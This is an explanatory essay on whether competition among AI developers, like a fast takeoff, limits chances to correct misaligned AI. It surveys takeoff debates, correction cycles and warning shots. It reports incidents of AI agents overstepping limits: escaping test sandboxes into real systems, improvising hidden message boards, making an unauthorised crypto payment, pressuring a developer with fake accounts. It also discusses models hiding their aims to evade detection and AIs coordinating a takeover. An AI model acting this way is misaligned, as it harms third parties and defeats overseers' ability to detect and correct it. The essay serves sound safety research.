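# Competitive pressure as a substitute for fast takeoff in limiting chances to correct AI mistakes

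## The argument: few chances to fix mistakes, with or without fast progress

People who worry about catastrophe from AI disagree about how many chances there will be to fix a dangerous system before it does permanent harm. The older argument for expecting very few, perhaps only one, is that AI will go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or months. A newer argument is that the danger does not depend on such fast progress. If developers race each other and safety work slows them down, they could make hardly more fixes in years of gradual progress than they would have in a few weeks.

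The systems at issue are misaligned, which means they pursue aims their developers did not intend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gave an early and extreme example in which people ask a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, starts from the less exotic point that money, computers and influence help with almost any aim. A capable system with the wrong aim therefore has a reason to acquire them and to stop people from taking them back. This distinguishes it from nuclear contamination, which is also hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

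Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean people noticing such behaviour and stopping it. It is more useful to define the word slightly more broadly, as noticing that a system is misaligned or harmful and stopping, repairing or replacing it before the harm is irreversible. Laboratory staff who see a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can easily shut it down, but they may not be able to if it has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world.

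### Trial and error, and what a fast takeoff does to it

Engineers make most technology safe by learning from its failures. When cars crash, they work out why and build safer ones. Bostrom points out that human attitudes to risk also grew out of hazards that recur and leave survivors, such as car accidents, poisonous foods, epidemics and even Chernobyl.

Experts can usually learn from even their bad errors. Michael Nielsen's *Which Future?* (2026) recalls the Castle Bravo test of 1954, when American designers expected a thermonuclear bomb to yield 6 megatons and it yielded 15. The fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation, but the designers could still find out what they had got wrong. Nine years earlier, there had been some concern that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That was physically impossible, but if the fear had been right,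 nobody would have been left to run a second test. Bostrom argues that existential risks in general require precautions in advance, because nobody can learn from the error afterwards.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far more capable than people. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence* Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, a fast one takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. A simpler division is enough for most purposes: fast if takeoff lasts days to months, slow if it lasts years or longer. Bostrom's account of what sets the speed is a ratio:

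rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. Suppose the AI comes to supply most of the effort, in proportion to its own intelligence. Its intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, but linearly if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. Whether takeoff is fast therefore depends on how quickly research gets harder, and people still dispute where automating research would lead. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Tom Reed, 2026) argues that automating AI research is not sufficient for superintelligence.

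If takeoff is fast, there won't be time for many rounds of failure and redesign. The system may already be beyond people's control while they are still arguing about what its first odd behaviour meant. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* extends this worry to the political and ethical problems that very rapid AI progress would bring, since human institutions work much more slowly and would have no time for slow trial and error.

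The best-known version of the argument is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 list of obstacles to alignment, published on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. It concerns the first critical try, meaning the first occasion on which misaligned AI could permanently disempower people, so that nobody could learn from the failure. Yudkowsky grants that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems beforehand, and he thinks that with unlimited retries they would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed. But he argues that people lose the chance to retry at exactly the stage where weaker systems stop being a good guide.

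The older argument already included competition. In the same list, Yudkowsky writes that two years after the leading developer can build something able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do so. That sets a deadline that doesn't depend on how fast any one system improves. A careful leader who builds only weak, safe systems therefore gains little, because someone else will build a strong one.

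### Christiano's slow takeoff and Yudkowsky's objection

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, set out the main alternative in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", and Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated it at length. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. A slow takeoff in this sense is still fast, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with the roughly 3% Christiano starts from.

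Christiano reasons that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will have a slightly worse one, which would already transform the economy and the balance of military power. The most dangerous systems would then arrive in a world that has some practice in handling powerful AI and is probably already alarmed. He still gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

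Yudkowsky accepts that there will be precursors but doubts that they will be much use as warnings. Chimpanzees, for example, have nearly all the brain machinery that humans have but far less than a tenth of the effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution was never optimizing chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers will be optimizing AI for it. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has reason to behave well and wait, but has reason to act once it can hide all of it. A small gain in ability could then turn a system that shows people nothing wrong into one that they cannot stop.

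Even if the operators see the danger and back off, Yudkowsky says, "somebody else will proceed anyways". This part of the objection doesn't depend on a discontinuity, so it would be just as strong in a takeoff lasting ten years.

He returned to gradual progress in May 2026, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), using the Maginot Line as an analogy. France began building this chain of border forts in 1929. In 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes forest, where the French had judged a quick advance unlikely. The battalions crossed in a continuous process, one after another, but France had no time to rebuild its defences between one battalion and the next. The chance to fix a mistake depends on how quickly the trouble grows compared with how quickly the defenders can act on what they learn. The analogy doesn't show how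 those speeds compare for AI, and forts are unusually slow to fix. Carlsmith notes, following a suggestion from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, that people can make some decisions quickly, such as recalling a product.

### What "takeoff" runs together

Much of the argument about speed mixes up several things. Carlsmith separates five:

- Fast takeoff: AI goes from a lower level of capability to a much higher and riskier one very rapidly.
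- Discontinuous takeoff: it does so much faster than an extrapolation from the past would have predicted.
- Concentrated takeoff: one actor or group, possibly an AI system itself, ends up with far more powerful AI than anyone else.
- Intelligence explosion: feedback loops in which AI improves AI lead to explosive growth, at least for a time.
- Recursive self-improvement: one particular system improves itself, then uses the improved abilities to do it again.

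A takeoff can have some of these features without the others. It could be fast and still follow earlier trends, with several developers close together and no AI feedback loop driving it. The features also make mistakes harder to correct in different ways. Speed leaves less time to correct them. Discontinuity makes the lessons of earlier systems less relevant, however much time there is, and concentration leaves fewer outsiders able to step in when something goes wrong. The two feedback processes matter mainly because they could cause the other features.

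Carlsmith thinks there could be serious risk without any of the five, and his argument assumes none of them. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He calls the original estimate subjective and highly unstable, so the number shouldn't be relied on much. The structure of the argument matters more here because it allows for the possibility that people lose control to many systems over a long period.

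### Is there still a critical try if progress is gradual?

Carlsmith begins a later essay, *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, by pointing out that critical tries aren't always worrying. A sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try with respect to whether the water is poisoned, but nobody minds because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes get very hard things right the first time. The moon landing worked because engineers had learned enough in lower-stakes settings that resembled it. So the worry about AI has to be that failure is reasonably likely and that people won't learn enough from lower-stakes practice.

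He then ties the critical try to the point when AIs gain a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to disempower or kill everyone. They could gain this advantage in four ways.

| Who has the advantage | What a takeover requires | Can gradual progress avoid the critical try? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One AI | That AI tries, without help from others | Plausibly, if the rest of the world keeps up with every single system |
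| Coordinated AIs | A set of AIs try together | Harder; likely to arrive eventually if development continues |
| Short-term correlated AIs | A set of AIs seek power within a short period, without coordinating | Harder still |
| Long-term correlated AIs | A set of AIs seek power over a long period, without coordinating | Easier than over a short period, if people correct each case as it comes |

The coordinated case is hard to prevent because the obvious protection against one powerful AI is other powerful AIs. Defending against a superintelligent hacker may take a superintelligent defender, and supervising an assistant nobody understands may take another AI. The better this works against any single system, the more people depend on a group of systems that could work together against them. Cutting the channels through which AIs coordinate would help, but it wouldn't prevent the short-term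 correlated case, in which a war, a disaster or one AI's visible attempt to seize power gives many systems the same reason to act at once.

Competition matters most directly for long-term correlation. Carlsmith imagines an AI escaping from a laboratory in one country and an unrelated AI later escaping in another. People have time to regain full control before the second escape if it comes six months after the first, but much less if it comes only a few days after. The six months help only if somebody uses them to contain the first AI and check whether other systems share the fault. Otherwise the failures accumulate, and people could lose control through a series of individually survivable events, without any sudden jump in AI capabilities.

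### Competition as a substitute for speed

The claim that competition can do the work of a fast takeoff can then take the form of three premises and a conclusion:

1. Slow progress gives people time between the first signs of serious misalignment and the first critical try.
2. Using that time to correct systems costs money, speed or position.
3. Developers in competition will not pay that cost, because each expects a rival to get ahead.
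4. So people will properly correct few failures before the stakes are too high.

Someone persuaded by Christiano can accept premise 1 and still reach the conclusion. Carlsmith illustrates the pressure behind premises 2 and 3 with a scenario in which scientists breed chimpanzees cleverer than people. The chimpanzees can design vaccines and devise winning business or military strategies, but in some circumstances they would seize power for themselves. People who decline to use them lose their senate races and fall behind their competitors. With AI, the disadvantages of caution include the "alignment tax", the extra cost, delay or lost performance of an aligned system compared with the best unaligned alternative. When one competitor takes risks, the next has a reason to take more, a feedback loop that researchers try to capture in formal models of races.

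The claim that racing leaves few chances to correct mistakes can be read in two ways. The strong reading is that ten years of racing would allow no more corrections than a takeoff lasting some weeks. The weaker reading is that racing allows fewer corrections than alignment turns out to require. The weaker reading is easier to believe and would be bad enough, but whether it is true depends on how hard alignment is, and there is no agreement about that.

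The usual reply, that gradual progress leaves room for trial and error and that AI systems will help, combines several objections to different steps of the argument. In a 2020 remark that Carlsmith quotes, Garfinkel expects that under gradual progress people would notice the problem well before it became catastrophic, and that they presumably or hopefully wouldn't "plough ahead" with systems that keep failing. He is counting on warning shots, which are visible but survivable failures that give evidence of a more serious danger. If developers do stop to fix what such failures reveal, premise 3 is false. Carlsmith finds reliance on warning shots overoptimistic, since recognizing a problem is different from solving it. But he grants that a system that can't follow instructions sensibly is of little use to anyone, so even a selfish developer has some reason to fix it. He also observes that drug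 companies compete for first-mover advantages without an evident race to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation and liability prevent one.

Premise 2 depends partly on how much AI helps. If AI systems do much of the safety research and monitor other systems, each correction takes less time and fewer resources. Someone could also accept all three premises but deny that the conclusion matters much, because a few corrections might be enough if one frightening failure leads to recalls, new laws or an international agreement that binds every developer at once.

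Yudkowsky, by contrast, doubts that repairs to weak systems carry over to strong ones. If he is right, the time in premise 1 is of little use even without competition, so competition does less harm by reducing it.

The first thing to find out is how many corrections can be made in a calendar year, and how many of them still work for stronger systems. Premise 2 depends on how much safety costs a developer and whether AI labour lowers that cost. Premise 3 depends on what companies and states do when holding back is expensive and nobody forces them to. The conclusion could still fail if people act in time once a failure is obvious to everyone.

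## How calendar time becomes usable corrections

Extra years of takeoff help only if people use them to correct mistakes. Fixing a misaligned system takes a full correction cycle: somebody notices a failure, works out why it happened, fixes it, and gets everyone whose systems share the fault to adopt the fix. The correction is usable if the cycle finishes in time to prevent the harm in question.

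Much of the recent evidence on how long these steps take comes from OpenAI, because it published a lot about its own failures in 2026. Evidence from one company in one year is a better guide to what can happen than to what usually happens.

### Noticing and explaining

Noticing a failure can take months, and it requires someone who is looking at the right records and has the authority to act on them. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes four cases in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) did things nobody had authorized. All four happened in June, and OpenAI didn't know about three of them until August or September. In one, a model under test found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and made a payment from it on June 26. The model had written down its doubts about whether it had permission, but OpenAI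 didn't find out about the payment until September.

Competition can make this step worse by cutting testing short. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI risks, says that developers often curtail planned safety evaluations when a rival announces a breakthrough, but doesn't measure how often. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees warned executives about poor monitoring of tests, months before models escaped from them. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible for the models to come out on time. This doesn't prove that competition was to blame, since a company without rivals has release dates too, but missing one does more harm to a company that has a rival.

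Developers can also get faster at noticing mistakes. OpenAI has AI judges review millions of conversations for misaligned behaviour, more than any human team could read, and some of what they find appears to have been imperceptible to the users. Conversations in which the user's mood gets worse are roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of the company's rules for its models, which gives some indication of where to look. It is less clear how well this would work on a system that was trying to hide something.

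Explaining a failure takes access to the model and its training history, and people with time to study them. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its technical report about five weeks after admitting its involvement. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) highlights a finding that in one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their proper tools were missing or broken, and were sometimes rewarded for it. Someone who knew only about the escape would strengthen the test's containment but wouldn't know to change the training too.

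Rivalry can slow this work because the people who could explain a failure could often be building the next model instead. It also encourages secrecy. In *Against racing to AGI* (artificial general intelligence, AI at least as good as the most competent people in every area of thought), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that racers hide their research so that competitors can't copy it. This leaves outsiders with less information for judging what went wrong.

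### Fixing the cause and spreading the fix

The fastest fix often removes the behaviour people can see. Carlsmith gives the example of penalizing a system for lying during training. This may teach it not to lie, or not to tell lies that people would detect, and the training gives it information about which lies people detect. The two results look the same at first, so a developer in a hurry has a reason to stop before finding out which one the training produced.

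A repair can also hide a problem by accident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one team saw signs of trouble in late May, and that a repair in early July happened to wipe out the message board that the agents had improvised. Tests resumed, and the agents had a new board by July 8, but the company detected the wider activity only on July 19. The people who made the repair hadn't understood what the board was for, so they fixed the problem without first explaining it, and the fix lasted a few days at most.

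Other developers' models may have the same fault. Sabin notes that Anthropic and Meta, two of OpenAI's competitors, said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing. If the causes were similar, a repair at OpenAI alone would have left at least two other companies exposed. For a fix to spread, other developers have to hear about the failure, believe that it applies to them and pay for the repair. On the last point, Carlsmith stresses that without strong coordination, the alignment tax holds back cautious developers and people who use aligned systems to defend against misaligned ones. Where a developer has published a model for anyone to download, nobody can make every user replace the old copy.

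Of the steps in correcting a failure, hearing about it is the easiest to speed up. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI set itself a target of six business days to publish cases that are ready for disclosure, twelve for cases that need a minor investigation, and longer for complex cases involving third parties. The company said that no industry-wide standard existed, though The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm. But those periods start when the developer becomes aware of the problem, which took more than two months in the case of the cryptocurrency wallet.

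### Carlsmith's doubts about warning shots

Carlsmith has three reasons for doubting that warning shots will be enough.

Recognizing a problem may not lead to a solution in time, even with extra attention and money, and some apparent solutions will only teach a system to avoid detection.

More capable systems will probably also show fewer visible failures, even if nobody has got better at aligning them, because they are better at predicting what people want to see and which attempts at gaining power people would catch. A quiet period could therefore mean that the fixes worked or that the systems have learned to wait for a better opportunity. People might even conclude that the earlier failures came from a lack of intelligence and that more intelligence has fixed the problem. Carlsmith adds that the period of open misbehaviour could be very short or never happen, because a system that understands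 why power is useful may soon understand how to avoid being caught seeking it. This could be true even if AI capabilities in general improve gradually.

Finally, some people will go ahead despite knowing about the risk. They may think it is lower than others do, or accept it for profit, power or a competitive advantage. Carlsmith finds it plausible that at some point nearly all reasonably cautious developers will know that certain agents are prone to seek power in some circumstances, but that others will still use them.

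Competition matters most to the last of these. It can contribute to the first by taking researchers and time away from the problem. But a system capable of hiding its aims would be hard to correct even for a developer with no rivals or deadline, so competition doesn't explain every failure to correct a mistake.

Carlsmith doesn't think failure is certain, because a frightening incident could still provoke a strong response, even a worldwide ban on some kinds of system. High-profile nuclear accidents, for example, contributed to large cuts in the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States. One such incident might lead people to correct many systems at once, including some that had not yet failed.

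### A worked count

An illustration with invented numbers makes it easier to see how much competition would have to do. Suppose takeoff lasts *T* months, a correction cycle takes *c* months, and each cycle starts when the last one ends. Then

completed corrections = *T* / *c*, rounded down

Some of these will only hide the symptom, and the ones that count are those that reach the cause.

| Illustrative case | Takeoff (months) | Cycle (months) | Completed | Reach the cause |
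| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow, no rivalry | 60 | 12 | 5 | 5 |
| Slow, rivalry delays adoption | 60 | 16 | 3 | 3 |
| Slow, rivalry delays adoption and half the fixes only hide the symptom | 60 | 16 | 3 | 1 or 2 |
| Short, no rivalry | 12 | 12 | 1 | 1 |

The four-month delay reduces the number of corrections possible in five years from five to three, because three cycles take 48 months and the remaining 12 are too few for a fourth. If half the fixes are also superficial, five years of racing may produce no more real corrections than one year without racing.

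However, this result depends heavily on the numbers assumed. Delay alone would have to stretch the cycle from 12 months to more than 30 before 60 months allowed only one correction. The comparison also somewhat overstates the effect of rivalry, because it treats every fix made without rivalry as a good one. If half of all fixes would be superficial anyway, the slow takeoff without rivalry yields two or three real corrections, and the 12-month takeoff has an even chance of yielding one. Rivalry then makes a difference of only about one correction. Blaming competition for bad fixes requires showing that developers would have made better ones without it.

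The time available for corrections also ends at the first critical try, which may come before takeoff is over. If it comes in month 40, there is time for three 12-month cycles or two 16-month cycles.

### Overlapping cycles, quick recalls and other people's failures

The biggest problem with this count is that corrections can overlap. Suppose people start a new cycle every three months. In a 60-month takeoff, they complete 17 cycles if each takes 12 months and 15 if each takes 16. The four-month delay then removes two corrections out of 17, rather than two out of five. The 12-month takeoff still allows only one. Even if half of the 15 are superficial, the slow takeoff with rivalry is far better than the short one without it.

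Whether cycles can overlap depends on the faults. One team can work on a model that lies to users while another works on a model that hunts for passwords. But neither team can start on a failure that appears only in a stronger system nobody has built yet, or only once an earlier fix is in place. A fix for deception may just have taught the system to deceive better, and people might have to watch several later systems to find out. The one-at-a-time count is probably about right for faults like these and much too pessimistic for most others.

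Some corrections, such as recalls, are also very quick. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Stopping a system may be enough to prevent a particular harm. It doesn't complete the cycle, since the fault remains in the training method and perhaps in other companies' models, but it gives people time to find the fault. Someone has to be willing to stop the system, though. Sabin reports that a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious agent activity on June 27, about two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face, and that on-call staff decided the test could continue.

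Competition also adds experiments, which the simple count leaves out. If five developers build systems in different ways, they will run into more kinds of failure than one would, and some of those failures will appear early, in systems too weak to do much damage. Each developer could learn from the others' failures as well as its own, which a single project can't do. The advantage is smaller if the developers keep their failures secret, or if their methods are so similar that they all discover the same fault. Even then, the repetition suggests that the fault lies in the method and not only in one company's carelessness. But all five developers then have to adopt the fix, and any one of them could cause the irreversible failure.

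More corrections don't always mean more safety, either. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, compare the interval between changes in capability with the time an adequate response takes. If a new model comes out every four months and a correction takes twelve, the fix for one model is ready when its third successor appears. They caution that this mismatch alone doesn't show that existing safeguards are inadequate, because they may have margin to spare. If corrections carry over to later models, a few could be plenty; otherwise, fifteen might not be enough.

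### Shortening time and wasting it

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says in a single sentence that a race would probably reduce the time the world has to work on alignment and that it would divert time and resources from safety research. People often merge these two claims. Both may well be true, but only the diversion of time and resources makes competition a substitute for fast takeoff. If racing squeezes 60 months of progress into a few months, competition has caused a fast takeoff, and the older argument about speed still applies. If takeoff still lasts 60 months but people make one or two real corrections when they could have made five, competition has limited corrections in the way people used to expect speed to.

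Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suppose, for simplicity, that racing makes AI development twice as fast. Researchers would then have half as long to use each generation of systems for safety work before stronger ones replaced it. They would get less done at each level of capability even if defenders of racing are right that safety research needs the most advanced systems to study, and that slowing AI down would therefore slow safety research too.

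A close race also gives developers a reason to put most of their human and AI labour into improving capabilities and fending off rivals. In the illustration, doubling the speed cuts 60 months to 30, which leaves time for two 12-month cycles. If this diversion of labour stretches each cycle to 16 months, there is time for only one.

Racing can also waste good safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that tests for dangerous capabilities and audits for hidden aims are much less useful to a developer who can't hold back when the results are bad. Such a developer might promptly notice every failure without correcting any.

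Developers can recover time lost to speed only by slowing down, either voluntarily or under a common rule. They can recover some of the wasted time without slowing down, for example by monitoring tests properly, reporting failures to each other and keeping enough people on safety work. The European deadlines are a small example of a policy that shortens one part of the cycle.

In principle, policy can remove a limit on corrections that comes from competition, but not one that comes from the technology. If retraining and testing a model takes six months, a law can't shorten that to one. But if four months pass because each company is waiting for the others to adopt an expensive fix first, a rule that binds them all could save that time. There is therefore more hope of fixing a shortage of corrections caused by competition than an equal shortage caused by AI improving too fast.

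This position may be hard to get out of. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that legislation takes time, especially in democracies, and that faster AI development doesn't speed it up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that regulation is hard to achieve beyond a sovereign state's borders. Still, even a late rule could help. If one that removed the four-month delay took effect in month 36 of the 60-month illustration, people working on one correction at a time would complete four instead of three.

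## What trial and error has fixed in AI alignment so far

Optimists about gradual progress expect developers to make many corrections before the stakes get too high. Garfinkel thinks this because he expects problems to be obvious well before they are catastrophic. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, said in a 2019 interview with the research group AI Impacts that he expected developers who ran into a safety problem to fix it, rather than paper over it and release the system again. Both predictions depend on how people behave as well as on how AI develops.

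OpenAI made trial and error its official strategy. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote in 2023 that a slow takeoff would give people more time to learn by experiment how to make AI safe. The company therefore preferred to release a series of gradually stronger systems, a policy called iterative deployment, so that nobody would have only "one shot to get it right". Users find faults that testers miss, and developers can fix them in the next model. But a company racing to make money would also release models early, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the policy or competition is behind a release.

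The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan rely less on the developers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that organizations adopt AI much more slowly than laboratories improve it, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. They say a system will have to prove itself on less important decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones, and that a system that takes instructions absurdly literally would fail that test. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they called AI transformative and expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still thought human and organizational change would set the pace of its effects. If they are right, the time available to correct mistakes depends mainly on how long organizations are willing to wait, and competition could shorten that wait.

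AI is also unusually well suited to trial and error in some ways. Unlike aircraft engineers, who can't crash the same plane twice, AI developers can put identical copies of a model into the same situation a thousand times, change its training and try again. Most failures so far have done little damage, and developers usually have a transcript of what happened.

### Shlegeris on what slow takeoff changes

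Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organization Redwood Research, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 35%, but thinks a few years with roughly human-level AI would make a big difference. His argument is about the level of ability at which AIs would start plotting against people and the level at which they would succeed.

If AIs start plotting against people long before they could win, people can catch them and test which remedies work. If AIs could win long before they would want to, people will have very capable assistants that aren't working against them. The worst case is that AIs start plotting and become able to win at about the same time. Fast progress makes this more likely, because AIs then cross even a large gap in ability quickly.

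Yudkowsky replied with some rough arithmetic. He supposed that 24 things change between the AIs that people can survive getting wrong and the ones they can't. Twelve of these changes show visible early signs, and researchers are clever enough to foresee and test for another six. If the remaining six cause a third of the remedies to fail, he said, everyone dies.

Shlegeris doubts that so much would change at once if progress were gradual. The arithmetic also assumes that every remedy has to work. If any one of several monitors can catch a dangerous system, it may be fine for a third of them to fail. But Shlegeris concedes that AI companies will probably be much more reckless than the careful experimenters he has in mind. People could learn from weaker systems, as he argues, but developers racing each other might not.

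### Catching misalignment instead of preventing it

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) sets out a procedure for taking it. The name comes from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The essay assumes that a proper science of alignment won't be ready in time for the first AI systems with the abilities of human experts, and that the industry is too competitive for anyone to count on waiting for it. Developers should therefore get very good at catching and repairing misalignment:

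1. Train the model to be helpful, harmless and honest with the usual methods.
2. Audit it at several points, using many methods at once, including ones that examine its internal workings.
3. If there is a warning sign, find the approximate cause.
4. Rewind the training to before the problem, change it and try again.
5. Repeat until the warning signs stop, then keep monitoring the model after release.

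If attempts keep failing in the same way, the developer should change plans and explain why alignment looks so hard. In the essay's modest real-world example, partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 cheated on coding tasks, and Anthropic partly fixed this by adjusting the training.

The proposal assumes that the loop will end after a fairly small number of rounds and that a model that gets through is very likely to be aligned. According to the essay, the second assumption could fail because a developer who retries often enough may end up selecting a model that evades the tests. The essay suggests that thousands of rounds might be harmless with half a dozen or more excellent tests, but that a handful could be too many with only two or three.

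Some simple probability shows how much depends on this. Let *m* be the chance that any one attempt at training produces a misaligned model, and *e* the chance that the tests miss it. If aligned models always pass, then

chance that a passing model is misaligned = *me* / (*me* + 1 − *m*)

| Chance that an attempt is misaligned | If tests miss 5% of misaligned models | If tests miss 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
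| 10% | 0.6% | 2% |
| 50% | 5% | 17% |
| 95% | 49% | 79% |

Retrying does no harm in itself if *m* and *e* stay the same, because the formula doesn't depend on the number of attempts. But repeated failure is evidence that *m* is high. With tests that miss 5%, a developer in the middle row would need about two attempts on average to get a pass, and one in the bottom row about ten. A model that passes at the tenth attempt deserves much less trust than one that passes at the second, and less still if the developer has been adjusting the training to satisfy the tests, since that raises *e*.

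Using more tests lowers *e* only if the tests fail for different reasons. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safety techniques that each fail a tenth of the time. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one in ten if they are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that many existing techniques share failure modes.

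Each retry may mean throwing away much of an expensive training run. The essay says that if alignment turns out to be slow and costly, the plan works only if competition and regulation leave developers enough time. It also says that investigating warning signs more deeply is prudent if a developer has reasonable assurance that others aren't already taking much greater risks. So one reckless company could reduce how much checking a careful one thinks is worthwhile.

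### Better behaviour in sandboxes

The best recent evidence for trial and error comes from tests of whether AI agents stay inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits their access to files, tools and networks. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3%, and Mythos 5.2, launched in November, in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The rate fell by more than 90% in about five months, much faster than the 12-month correction cycle in the earlier illustration, though these results cover only one company.

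*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic now runs on new Claude models before release. Siren gives a model a routine task in a sandbox with a weakness, and places something outside the sandbox that would help the model finish. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (Yang, 2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Siren has 26 kinds of sandbox and more than 1,700 scenarios. The instructions may stress urgency, but they never give the model permission to leave the sandbox.

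Siren measures reaching outside separately from misaligned use, which means using what is there without a reasonable belief that this is allowed. Misaligned use fell from 25.8% of scenarios for Mythos 5 to 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and to between 0.6% and 1.6% for the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2. These newer models are much less likely to misuse what they find, but they still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios.

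Adding detail to the model's instructions also helps and takes little effort. Attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96% when the instructions described the sandbox, specified what was off limits and directed the model to stop and report if it lacked permission. Combining these instructions with a tool for reporting weaknesses and an automatic check on commands reduced misaligned use to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5.

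However, Yang reports that Anthropic doesn't fully know why its newer models improved. Its researchers think training on examples and tasks that teach respect for boundaries may have helped. Without a full explanation, Anthropic may undo the improvement the next time it changes its training.

The safety rules of AI models are also getting harder to get around. The British government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the time the institute's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak" (a general way past a model's rules) rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The testers still got past the safeguards of every system. This evidence is easier to trust than most because the testers were trying to make the model misbehave, so it couldn't pass just by behaving well while they watched.

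### What the tests before release missed

Mythos 5 had looked fairly good when Anthropic launched it. Its system card (the developer's published report on a model's tests), *Claude Fable 5*, rated its behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's and better than that of nearly all earlier Claude models. The card also noted that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user's benefit, apparently aware that they were wrong.

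In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave the model a hacking exercise on a simulated network and left its internet access on. In nine of 43 runs the model acted outside the exercise, affecting real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic's tests had found this tendency but had not shown how far the model would go. By September Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, because of what it had learned from these and similar incidents.

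Some of the other incidents became known only because a competitor disclosed its own. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that this led Anthropic to search its own records. Nine days later, Anthropic published three cases of Claude models getting into real organizations' systems.

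That search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A developer can evidently search hundreds of millions of transcripts once it has a reason to.

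### Fixes that carry over and fixes that don't

A fix is much more useful if it also works in situations the developer didn't train for. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) tested this on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the model's own misbehaviour to about zero on a test of fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well.

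When a model fails a test, the obvious thing for a developer to do is train it on similar cases. This improved the score on that test but not on separate audits, so anyone who looked only at the original test would think it had worked.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods generalize, since Lindsey was describing how often the methods in use fail to do so.

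### Wentworth's argument about hidden problems

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) argues that people will probably survive if they can see the problems with AI and keep working on them. He concludes that catastrophes should come mostly from problems that trial and error doesn't catch, so researchers should concentrate on those.

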